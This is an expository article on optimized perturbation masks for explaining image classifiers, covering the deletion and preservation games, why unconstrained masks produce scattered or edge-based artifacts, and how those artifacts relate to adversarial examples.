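# Adversarial artifacts in optimized perturbation masks

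## Explaining an image classifier by optimizing a mask

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "truck". People can learn almost nothing about why a picture got its label by reading the network's weights, so researchers have built methods that mark the parts of the picture on which the label depended. One family of methods removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing* and distinguish them by three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it examines, and how it summarizes the results.

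An optimized perturbation mask is meant to show which pixels an image classifier used to make a prediction. Gradient descent searches for a small set of pixels whose removal destroys the prediction, or whose retention preserves it, and the user reads that set as the explanation. When every pixel can vary freely, the search often returns a faint or scattered pattern instead. This pattern, called a mask artifact, changes the output as intended but does not mark the evidence the model used on the unaltered image.

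### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

For each class c, the last layer of a classifier computes a class score S_c, a number with no fixed range. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The difference matters when optimizing an input, because P_c can change while S_c stays the same. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. Raising the second score to 5 lowers that probability to 0.50. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, optimized the raw score when they generated images typical of a class. Work on masks has used both, and f_c can stand for either.

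The gradient of f_c with respect to the image gives, for each color channel of each pixel, the rate at which f_c would change if the channel's value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. A saliency map gives each pixel an importance value. Simonyan and colleagues set this value to the largest gradient magnitude among the pixel's three color channels.

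### What came before the mask

A direct way to test whether part of an image matters to a classifier is to cover it and see how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball".

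The result depends on the chosen size of the square. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different saliency method, compares squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and recommends 35×35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. The square also covers only one place at a time, which is a more serious limit. If a picture contains two dogs, covering either one may barely lower the score because the other is still visible. Each dog then looks unimportant, though together they account for the label.

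One-step gradients have a different weakness, which is that they describe only very small changes around the original image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w for every image, so the saliency map never changes. The problem is milder in deep networks, which are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi think it helps explain why gradient maps highlight regions with no obvious content. They instead define explicitly what "removing" a region means, then search for the best region to remove.

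### The mask and the blended image

A mask m is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with the matching pixel of a reference image r. Values in between mix the two:

x_m = m·x + (1 − m)·r

Here x is the original image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the original and 120 in a grey reference, a mask value of 0.75 gives 0.75·200 + 0.25·120 = 180.

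Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements: a constant average color, independent random noise at each pixel, and blur. The formula covers the first two directly. For blur, they let the mask control the width of a Gaussian filter at each pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. A simpler variant blurs the whole picture once and uses the blurred copy as r. Fong and Vedaldi print the filter width at pixel u as σ₀·m(u), so a mask value of 1 means full blur, the reverse of their other two cases. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, print σ_max·(1 − m(u)), which agrees with the rule that 1 keeps the pixel. Readers should check the direction in each paper they consult. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, restates Fong and Vedaldi's objective with a mask whose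 high values mark what to remove.

No replacement for the masked pixels is neutral. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a constant green fill, which may resemble grass and so lead a classifier to predict animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blurring adds less misleading evidence but also removes less of the original image, because broad shapes like mountains remain visible. Covert and colleagues do not count blurring as full removal, since each blurred pixel still depends on the original pixels.

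### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi set up two searches. In the deletion game, the goal is the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

minimize over m: λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x_m)

The first term adds up 1 − m over all pixels, which is the total amount deleted, and multiplies it by a constant λ. The second term is the class's score after the deletion. For an untouched image the first term is zero and the second is high, and for a fully replaced image the reverse is true. λ determines how much deletion a given drop in the score can offset. Suppose f_c is a probability, the image has 224×224 pixels and λ is 0.0001. Lowering the probability from 1 to 0 can then offset the penalty for at most 10,000 fully deleted pixels, about a fifth of the image.

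The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced:

minimize over m: λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x_m)

Now the first term charges for every pixel kept, and the minus sign turns a high score into a gain.

The two games can select quite different regions of the same picture. Dabkowski and Gal ran both on a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region contained little more than part of one seal's face, with its whiskers. A person would have trouble recognizing that fragment, but the classifier labeled it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region was much larger. This is expected when evidence is redundant, because the destroying region has to cover every copy of the evidence, while a single copy is enough to preserve the label.

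Several later methods therefore use both objectives. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, add the two together and report that this helps locate the boundaries of the relevant region. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, apply both objectives to models that give free-text answers to questions about images. They replace the class score with the log-probability of the answer words that depend most on the image.

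### How the search runs

The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the mask changes. For the deletion game the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi began with the smallest centered disc whose blurring achieved 99% of the drop in score that blurring the entire picture would cause. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi began with all ones, so that nothing was deleted.
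2. Blend the image with the reference, run the classifier on x_m, and backpropagate to the mask. By the chain rule, the slope of the objective at pixel u is −λ + g(u)·(x(u) − r(u)), where g(u) is the gradient of f_c with respect to the blended image at that pixel and the product sums over the color channels.
3. Move each mask value a small step against its slope. Fong and Vedaldi used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.1.
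4. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat, about 300 times in Fong and Vedaldi's version and 1,600 in the 2019 one.

Given the slope in step 2, plain gradient descent lowers the mask value at u, and so starts to delete the pixel, when g(u)·(x(u) − r(u)) is larger than λ. The product measures how much the pixel's difference from the reference currently supports the class, and λ is the penalty for deleting the pixel.

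Every round computes the gradient afresh on the partly deleted image. In the picture with two dogs, the second dog's pixels may have small slopes at first and large ones once the first dog has faded. The search can therefore reveal that two regions matter jointly, which neither a sliding square nor a single gradient can show. It takes hundreds of passes through the network, while a gradient map takes one. Dabkowski and Gal considered this too slow for real-time use and trained a second network to predict masks in a single pass.

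The other advantage is that a user can test the result by editing the picture. For an image labeled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they perturbed each by hand, the spoon affected the score more, probably because the chocolate-sauce pictures in ImageNet, the classifier's training set, contain more spoons than jars. In another image, a competing method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the mask lowered it considerably. Both masks came from a version of the objective with added smoothness constraints, and the masks might have done worse on this test without them.

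### Deletion and insertion scores

Editing thousands of images by hand is impractical. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) automated it in *RISE* with two scores that researchers still use. Both scores start from a ranking of the pixels by importance. For a deletion mask, the pixels with the lowest values of m are the most important.

The deletion score is computed by removing pixels in that order, a batch at a time, and recording the class probability after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, and higher is better. An invented example with two saliency maps for the same picture shows the calculation, using the trapezoid rule for the area.

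| Fraction removed or restored | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Map A is better on both measures. For comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues measured 0.142 for deletion and 0.662 for insertion with a sliding square, using ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50, a standard network. Their method, which averages over thousands of random masks, reached 0.108 and 0.727.

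*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) explains these areas intuitively with a picture of an albatross, where a deletion score of 0.27 means that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the curve stays at 1 and then falls straight to 0. Map A scores 0.23, but the class still has a probability of 0.30 after a quarter of the pixels have been removed.

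The insertion and deletion scores use different replacements. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred picture because a plain canvas gives every inserted patch a sharp outline, and a classifier can mistake an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. Their stated aim for deletion, "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", is close to the description of an attack.

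### An objective with no term for evidence

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, by optimization, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found barely visible alterations of this kind for every image they tried.

The deletion game also optimizes the input of a fixed network and rewards a collapse in the correct class's score. Its objective has one term for the number of deleted pixels and one for the network's output, and neither measures whether the deleted pixels were evidence for the class. A mask that covers the dog's face and a mask that dims a few scattered background pixels are therefore equally good solutions if they have the same deletion penalty and lower f_c by the same amount. If the scattered mask has a smaller penalty for the same drop, it is the better solution.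 Running the classifier again on the same blended image cannot distinguish the two, because the score drops in both cases. Fong and Vedaldi found scattered masks like this in 2017, so their published method restricts the mask. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) still cites the problem as a reason to give up free pixel masks altogether, since with that many degrees of freedom, an optimizer can satisfy the objective without producing a meaningful explanation.

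## Why an unconstrained mask settles on scattered patterns

### The first reported cases

In their 2017 paper, Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that destroyed a correct prediction without covering the object. Both came from a version of the deletion game that lowered the classifier's top five labels together. For a picture of a cup, the search used constant color, noise and blur jointly, and the mask had highly structured swirls along the cup's rim. The other picture shows a pole against the sky. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues identify it as a maypole in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022). With a constant color as the replacement, the mask put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole.

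These two masks were partly constrained. The settings printed with both pictures include a nonzero weight on total variation (TV), which penalizes rough masks by summing the differences between neighboring mask values. In the sky example the weight is 0.01, the same as in the paper's successful masks. Those masks used blur as the replacement, and the choice of replacement matters a good deal.

Dabkowski and Gal give a third case. Their classifier labeled a photograph "tabby cat" with high confidence. They then multiplied the image by an optimized mask, which faded some pixels towards black. A person could barely see the changes, but the classifier no longer recognized a tabby cat.

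All three are mask artifacts, and a mask can produce such a result in two ways:

- **Selected evidence** consists of real pixel contributions of one sign, picked out of a sum in which other pixels cancelled them.
- **Introduced evidence** consists of edges or textures that the mask itself creates and that the original image did not contain.

Dabkowski and Gal use "introduced evidence" more broadly, for anything a replacement adds, including the color of a fill. The sharp marks in the sky look like introduced evidence in the narrower sense. The faint cat mask could be either kind or a mixture, and its appearance doesn't show which. Selected evidence is simpler to analyze because it already occurs in a linear classifier.

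### The gradient with respect to the mask

The slope that guides the search follows from the blend formula. For color channel k of pixel u, differentiating the blended value x_m(u,k) with respect to m(u) leaves the difference between image and reference:

∂x_m(u,k)/∂m(u) = x(u,k) − r(u,k)

The value m(u) affects no other pixel of the blended image, so the chain rule involves only the color channels at u:

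∂f_c/∂m(u) = Σ_k ∇f_c(x_m)(u,k)·(x(u,k) − r(u,k))

This quantity, s(u), is the rate at which the class score rises as the mask keeps more of pixel u. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 160, the reference is a grey of 120, and the network's gradients in the three channels are 0.001, −0.002 and 0.0005. Then s(u) = 0.08 − 0.12 + 0.02 = −0.02. Deleting a little of this pixel would raise the score, so the deletion game keeps it.

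Fong and Vedaldi derive the special case of an untouched image and a black reference, where s(u) is the gradient times the pixel value. For a linear classifier this gives w·x, which depends on the image, unlike the plain gradient w. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, obtain the same form for sequences of masks that gradually replace an image. Their factor is the reference minus the image, because their masks mark what to replace. If the mask sets the width of a blur filter at each pixel, the difference x − r becomes the rate at which the pixel's color changes with the mask value, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

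Nothing in the formula ties m(u) to the mask values around it. The optimizer can adjust each pixel separately to change the score, and the pixel's neighbors matter only through the network's gradient. That gradient does not reliably identify coherent regions. Sagemüller and Verdier describe plain gradient maps as very noisy, so two adjacent pixels of the same dog can easily have values of s(u) with opposite signs. An unconstrained mask can then delete one and keep the other.

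The size penalty makes this worse. Since λ is the same for every pixel, deleting the pixels with the largest s(u), wherever they lie, lowers the score with the smallest penalty. A region's total contribution does not affect this choice. An object made of thousands of weakly contributing pixels can account for the entire prediction, yet deleting it lowers the score only slightly per pixel.

The penalty also sums partial deletions, so dimming ten pixels by 10% each adds as much to it as deleting one pixel completely. If the ten pixels have the same s(u) as the one, the effect on the score is also the same to a first approximation. An artifact can therefore be faint and widespread as easily as sharp and sparse.

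### Why blur gives weaker levers than grey or noise

The second factor in s(u) is the difference between the image and the reference. In a patch of clear sky with a brightness of 200, a grey reference of 120 gives a difference of 80. A blurred copy of the image has almost the same brightness there, say 199, and gives a difference of 1. For the same network gradient, s(u) is therefore 80 times as large with the grey reference.

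Random noise also gives large differences, and they vary in sign. If the noise value is 140 at one sky pixel and 250 at the next, the differences are 60 and −50. By choosing which pixels to replace, the search can darken some points of the sky and brighten others, forming a pattern. This works as long as the noise stays fixed during the search. As this reasoning predicts, Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant color produced artifacts more readily than blur. They attributed this to the sharp color contrasts that those replacements allow.

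Dabkowski and Gal point out that with a blurred reference, a mask can only add blur in selected places, which makes strong high-frequency patterns harder to produce. But the small difference between the image and the reference, x − r, also leaves broad shapes visible after blurring, so the search is less able to remove evidence as well as to create artifacts.

In fur, foliage or printed text, a heavy blur changes pixel values a great deal, so the mask can still have a strong effect on the classifier's output there. This may be why blur alone was not enough for Fuxin Li's group at Oregon State University, which built the mask-optimization methods I-GOS and iGOS++. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) lists a heavily blurred reference as one of several measures the group needed to avoid adversarial masks, alongside added noise and a modified smoothness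 penalty. The group also checked that the fully blurred picture had a class probability near zero, since some earlier work had blurred too little to remove the evidence.

### A linear example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. A linear classifier gives an image of 50,000 pixels a score of 10, and the class wins as long as the score is above zero, so its margin is 10. Replacing the whole image with the reference gives a score of zero. In a linear classifier each pixel's contribution is fixed, and s(u) is exactly that contribution. The score of any blend is

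S(x_m) = Σ_u m(u)·s(u)

The object covers 5,000 pixels, each contributing +0.002, which adds up to 10. The other 45,000 pixels are background. Half of them contribute +0.01 and half contribute −0.01, scattered at random, so together they contribute nothing. (An independent coin toss for each pixel would leave a net background contribution of around 2 in either direction. Exact halves keep the arithmetic simple.)

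| Pixels removed | Cost in pixels | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The whole object | 5,000 | 0 |
| The whole background | 45,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 background pixels at random | 1,000 | about 10, give or take 0.3 |
| 1,000 positive background pixels | 1,000 | 0 |

A person would want an explanation to reflect the first two rows, which show that the class loses its entire margin without the object and that removing the background changes nothing. But the goal of the deletion game is to find the smallest set of pixels whose removal destroys the score. The scattered background pixels in the last row are the correct solution to the problem as posed, because deleting them destroys the score with a fifth as many pixels as deleting the object.

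These pixels did support the class, each contributing +0.01, five times as much as a pixel of the object. On the unaltered image, the 22,500 positive background pixels add 225 to the score and the 22,500 negative ones subtract 225. Removing 1,000 of the positive pixels lowers the score by 10 because the negative pixels they had offset are still there. The calculation is correct, but the mask has selected only positive contributions from a background whose contributions sum to zero, and whether such a selection explains anything is a separate question.

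The same scattered set also solves the preservation game. If the search keeps those 1,000 pixels and replaces the other 49,000, the score is still 10, as on the full image. The set is therefore both sufficient and destructive, so it would also satisfy a combination of the two objectives. Any 1,000 of the 22,500 positive background pixels would work, and two such sets drawn at random would share only about 44 pixels.

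Gradient descent reaches a less conspicuous version of the same solution. Suppose it starts from a mask of all ones, with λ = 0.005, and stops when the score reaches zero. The slope of the objective at each pixel is s(u) − λ. For object pixels this is 0.002 − 0.005, which is negative, so descent would raise their mask values, but clipping holds them at 1. The same happens to the negative background pixels. Only the positive background pixels have a positive slope, 0.005, and the mask values of all 22,500 fall at the same rate. The score reaches zero when each has lost 4.4% of its mask value. For a sky pixel of brightness 200 and a grey reference of 120, this changes the brightness by less than 4 levels out of 255. Even a classifier with no hidden layers can yield a mask as faint as the one that removed "tabby cat".

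No choice of λ isolates the object. Above 0.01, deleting any pixel makes the objective worse. Between 0.002 and 0.01, only deleting background pixels can improve it. Below 0.002, deleting the object's pixels also improves it, but deleting any positive background pixel improves it more. Even when λ is zero, the background pixels fall five times as fast as the object's, and the object accounts for less than 1% of the drop in the score by the time it reaches zero.

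The mask settles on scattered background pixels only if they have stronger individual effects than object pixels and there are enough of them to use up the margin. Neither condition depends on the background's total contribution. If each background pixel contributed +0.001 or −0.001, for example, a scattered set would need 10,000 pixels, and the object's 5,000 pixels would make a smaller mask. A coarse mask grid changes the result because it masks neighboring pixels together, so most of their positive and negative contributions still cancel.

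### What a nonlinear network adds

In a linear classifier, a pixel contributes the same amount to the score regardless of its neighbors. The early layers of a convolutional network compare neighboring pixels, and many of their filters respond to edges, so a mask can also change the score by creating edges.

Consider a flat part of an image, where x has one constant value and r another. For two neighboring pixels u and v, the difference in the blended image is

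x_m(u) − x_m(v) = (m(u) − m(v))·(x − r)

Where neither the original image x nor the reference r has an edge, any edge in the blend comes from a step in the mask, multiplied by the difference x − r. A rough mask therefore adds its own pattern to the picture. This is a second reason why blur is safer than grey in smooth areas, since a blurred reference is close to the original there, which makes x − r close to zero and the pattern faint.

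A single artificial unit shows how this differs from selecting evidence. Suppose it subtracts the left pixel from the right one, subtracts a threshold of 5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs 0 on a flat sky of 200 and on a flat grey of 120. If the mask replaces only the left sky pixel with grey, the inputs are 120 and 200, and the unit outputs 75. Fading the left pixel just 10% of the way to grey gives 192 and 200, and the unit outputs 3. If later layers use this output as evidence for or against a class, the score changes because of an edge that the mask created.

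The activation arises only from the combination of one original pixel and one replaced pixel. Replacing the right pixel alone leaves the output at 0, so there is no positive contribution for the left pixel to cancel. Without the threshold and the cut at zero, the same unit would be linear, and the mask could be described as selecting evidence, since it would keep one pixel's contribution of +80 and remove the other's −80. In deep networks, the two kinds of artifact will often occur in the same mask, and they can be clearly separated only in simple cases like this one.

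*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) provides some direct evidence of such edges inside real networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi studied how to hide part of an image without the hiding itself affecting the output. In one test, they zeroed a central square of a dog photograph at every layer of ResNet-50. The activations after the first residual block showed a bright line along the top edge of the square. They suspect that the abrupt step from image to zeros triggers edge-sensitive filters. Consistent with this, the unwanted edge disappeared when they instead filled the border of the hidden area with averages of neighboring values.

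The effect is strong enough to change labels. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16×16-pixel patches from images in different orders, and accuracy fell faster when the order was random than when the most important patches went first. Their explanation is that scattered black patches look like a maze or a crossword puzzle, both ImageNet classes, whereas the most important patches tend to form one connected area. No optimizer chose these patterns, and a search that can adjust every pixel has far more freedom to find a pattern that the network classifies as something else.

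Sagemüller and Verdier argue that a classifier may also assign the blends created by partial mask values to entirely different classes. They compare these blends to a photograph of a person half-blended into a hallway, which a viewer might well report as a ghost but not as a person who is 50% present. Their algorithm therefore nudges mask values towards 0 or 1. Sharper values still create edges in flat areas, because by the formula above a full step from 0 to 1 produces the strongest edge.

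Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, build their definition of an explanation artifact on introduced edges alone. They call artificial edges artifacts because such edges can form patterns that activate the class label although the original image has no such pattern. In one of their examples the edges form a barn. To measure the effect they propose a hallucination score:

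HS = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edges in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

If the original has 4,000 edge pixels and the mask adds 5,000 new ones, the score is 1.25. Kolek and colleagues computed this score for 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-18, comparing several kinds of mask optimized to preserve the label. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores, while very smooth masks scored close to zero. The unconstrained masks did best on another of their measures, the ratio of retained class probability to retained image information (measured as entropy).

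That result links unconstrained masks to introduced evidence across many images, whereas the earlier papers had shown single pictures. It is less informative about selected evidence, because an edge detector responds to visible steps in brightness, and a mask that dims thousands of pixels by 4% may not create any steps large enough to detect. A mask with a low hallucination score could therefore still have the kind of artifact in the linear example.

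### The number of free values

A mask for a 224×224 image has 50,176 free values. For their GoogLeNet masks, Fong and Vedaldi optimized a 28×28 grid and enlarged it eightfold in each dimension, which leaves 784 free values, 1/64 as many. Karimzadeh and colleagues use far fewer by describing the mask as the inside of a closed curve. The curve needs two numbers for the position of its center, one for its average radius, and two for each of the K waves that shape its outline. The total is 2K + 3, or 23 when K = 10.

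The count matters because every enlarged 28×28 mask is also a possible 224×224 mask. Freeing all the pixels therefore cannot worsen the best value of the objective, and any improvement must come from patterns that the coarse grid cannot represent. Some of these patterns may be small but real evidence. Li reports that a high-resolution mask revealed that a network sometimes diagnosed COVID-19 from characters printed on the X-ray, where a coarse map from another method had pointed only to the chest. But freeing the pixels also allows every scattered selection of them, and these selections vastly outnumber coherent regions.

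More free values also give the search more combinations of pixels to choose from. Suppose each of N pixels contributes +a or −a at random. A region-sized mask includes pixels of both signs, so its total is typically around a·√N, while a free mask can select only the positive pixels, which add up to about a·N/2. In the linear example, where N is 45,000 and a is 0.01, these totals are about 2 and 225.

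Li's experience fits this account. Masks from I-GOS tended to lower the deletion score by breaking up important features without covering them entirely. The network then failed to recognize the class when shown only the highlighted part, and the problem grew with mask resolution. Li's group therefore added the opposite objective in iGOS++, which also had to keep the score high when only the selected pixels were visible. Compared with I-GOS and older methods, this raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% at a resolution of 7×7, and from 59% to 72% at 28×28 and 224×224. The larger gain at high resolution suggests that one-sided artifacts did more damage there. This comparison would not reveal an artifact that satisfies both objectives, as in the linear example.

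Optimizing many free values does not always produce artifacts. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimize a full 224×224 mask with no smoothness penalty and still obtain compact regions. Their method, SEAMS, replaces the hidden parts with a changing mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the image, and randomly crops, shifts and recolors the blend at every step. Masks from repeated runs on the same network correlated at about 0.83 to 0.87. This agreement does not prove that the masks mark evidence, since gradient descent in the linear example would return the same faint artifact every time. But the SEAMS masks do show that requiring a mask to work under varied conditions can limit the search without reducing the number of free values.

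### Why better optimization does not cure the problem

The mask objective is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. But scattered masks can arise without this failure. In the linear example, the scattered set is the exact solution to the deletion game, so even a perfect optimizer would return it instead of the object.

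Li's group designed I-GOS to escape local optima. At each step, it evaluates the masked image at several degrees of fading towards a reference image and combines the gradients. This steers the search towards the reference, where the class score is known to be low. Li's group reports that this found better optima, but it then noticed the adversarial patterns in these improved masks. It responded by adding a second objective, noise and a new smoothness penalty, all of which change the problem instead of solving it more thoroughly.

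Sagemüller and Verdier reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They optimize a path of masks that replaces more and more of the image at a constant rate, and score the path by the average class probability along the way. A score near 1 means that the classifier keeps predicting the same class until almost none of the original image remains. Without regularization, gradient descent often produced near-perfect scores, which they take as a sign that it comes close to the global optimum. Yet they warn that masks can change a classification "in ways that involve completely different neural activations", in which case a high score is of little use for explaining the original prediction.

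Sagemüller and Verdier also found that the highest scores were suspicious. On 100 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they optimized pairs of paths, one that kept the class and a similar one that lost it, and varied how strongly they smoothed the masks. With little smoothing, a separate cluster of very high scores appeared. At a smoothing width of 5 pixels, the cluster was gone and the masks' strongest points had begun to fall on the annotated objects more often, with the best result at 7 pixels. They note that landing on the object is an imperfect standard, because a classifier may really rely on the background. Still, smoothing made the masks more plausible even though it lowered the scores they were optimized for.

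One proposed explanation is that the decision boundary is crinkled. In this account, the region of image space that belongs to another class has thin folds that reach much closer to the original image than the bulk of that region does. A search for the smallest sufficient change will find the nearest fold, and a more thorough search will find it more reliably.

The effect of running the search for longer is less clear. Trędowicz and colleagues tested how well the top 10% of pixels preserve the label when interpolation from the surroundings fills in the rest. The average class probability was 79.6% after 50 optimization steps and 73.1% after 500. They attribute the decline to sparser masks, not to artifacts. A sparse mask ranks only a few pixels, so a test that always keeps 10% must include some unranked ones. Over the same range, their main deletion measure improved from 64.9 to 68.3. A lower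 score on one test after more steps is therefore not, by itself, evidence of adversarial patterns.

Training a network to predict masks can produce fewer artifacts than optimizing each mask directly. Dabkowski and Gal found that a mask optimized for a single image overfits to that image, and that only a large TV penalty keeps artifacts from forming. They also trained a mask-predicting network on 250,000 images with the same kind of objective. The network could in theory learn to produce adversarial masks, but they found this difficult in practice because it has to use the same weights for every image and cannot fit a pattern to the peculiarities of one.

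## How mask artifacts relate to adversarial examples

Dabkowski and Gal's faint "tabby cat" mask produced an adversarial example because it changed the label with a barely visible edit. The sharp marks in the sky around the maypole fit that term less well because they are easy to see. Mask artifacts also arise by accident from the user's own search, unlike attacks that deliberately alter an image or a model to make the explanation highlight the wrong region.

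### The two searches side by side

An ordinary attack looks for a change δ, with one number for every color channel of every pixel. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, write a typical version as

minimize over δ: (M(x + δ) − T)² + λ‖δ‖₂²

M is the margin, the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class. It is negative when another class scores higher. T is a negative target for the margin, and the last term sums the squared changes. Other attacks replace this penalty with a hard limit ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

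| | Deletion game with a free mask | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower the class score | Make another class win |
| Variables for a 224×224 image | 50,176, one per pixel | 150,528, one per color channel |
| Constraint | Mask values from 0 to 1, with a penalty on the total deleted | A limit or penalty on the size of δ |
| Usual starting point | A mask of all ones, or a deleted disc in the center | The original image |

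The searches also differ in which pictures they can reach. Rearranging the blend formula gives the change that a mask makes:

x_m − x = (1 − m)·(r − x)

All three channels of a pixel share one mask value, so a mask can only move the pixel along the straight line between its original color and its color in the reference image. For example, if a pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 180 and 160 and the reference is a grey of 120, a mask value of 0.5 gives 160, 150 and 140. No mask can brighten this pixel, and none can change its red value without also changing green and blue. An adversarial attack with ε = 8 can do both, but it can change each channel by at most 8 levels, while the mask can lower red by 80.

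A rough calculation shows how much this restriction weakens the mask. Suppose the score's gradient has the same magnitude G in every channel, with random signs, and every channel is equally far from the reference. An attack that changes each channel by ε can lower the score by about 3εG per pixel. A mask that changes each channel by ε has to move all three in directions fixed by the reference. At one pixel in eight, all three movements lower the score, for a drop of 3εG. At three in eight, two lower it and one raises it, for a drop of εG. Changing any of the remaining half would raise the score, so the best mask leaves those pixels alone. The average drop is 0.75εG, a quarter of what the attack achieves. Real gradients are less random, but the mask isn't limited to ε and can compensate with larger changes.

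The restriction matters even less in smooth areas. Suppose a sky has brightness 200 and the grey reference is 120, so a mask can only darken the sky. Deleting 5% everywhere lowers the brightness to 196, and varying the deletion between 0 and 10% can produce any greyscale pattern within 4 levels of that. A classifier unaffected by slight overall darkening will respond to this pattern much as it would to an ordinary attack with ε = 4.

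The size penalty also has an equivalent among attacks. For a greyscale image whose pixels all differ from the reference, it is a weighted sum of absolute changes:

λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) = λ Σ_u |δ(u)| / |r(u) − x(u)|

Changing a pixel by 10 levels incurs an eighth of the penalty for deleting it if the reference is 80 levels away, and half if the reference is 20 levels away. The search therefore tends to change pixels that already differ strongly from the reference. Spreading the change over more pixels does not in itself lower the penalty, unlike under Elliott and colleagues' squared penalty, which is ten times as large for one change of 80 levels as for ten changes of 8.

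For this reason a mask can also resemble a sparse attack, which changes a few pixels, or even one, by a large amount. A mask that deletes isolated pixels is a sparse attack limited to mixtures of each pixel's original color and the reference, rather than any of about 16.8 million colors. An attacker can make any change that such a mask can, so the best sparse attack never needs more pixels than the best mask.

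In the preservation game, most of the picture comes from the reference image, so the blend is easier to understand as r + m·(x − r), where r is the reference image, m is the mask and x is the photograph. The classifier can still confidently label a nearly uniform grey picture that contains only faint traces of the photograph. Such an artifact is an adversarial example built on the reference image instead of the photograph.

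### Why small changes can have large effects

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples, and each leads to different expectations about masks. In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that small changes work because they add up over many inputs. For a linear score w·x, changing every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by ε·Σ|w|. This sum grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 150,528 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.001, changing every input by one brightness level lowers the score by about 150.

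If this account is right, masks should be faint and spread over much of the image, and halving the deletion everywhere should halve the drop in the score. The linear example behaves this way. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) consider the account incomplete, because some adversarial examples violate the classifier's local linearity and less linear classifiers are not more robust.

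Accumulation over many pixels also cannot explain why changing a single pixel sometimes works. Elliott and colleagues describe an explanation based on exploding gradients. A deep network multiplies a change by one matrix after another, and changes in some directions grow at every layer. If each of 16 layers enlarges a change by a factor of 1.5, the change ends up about 657 times larger. Most changes grow far less, but an optimizer searches for those that grow most. A mask that exploits this could delete very few pixels and should disturb the intermediate layers much more than the size of the edit suggests.

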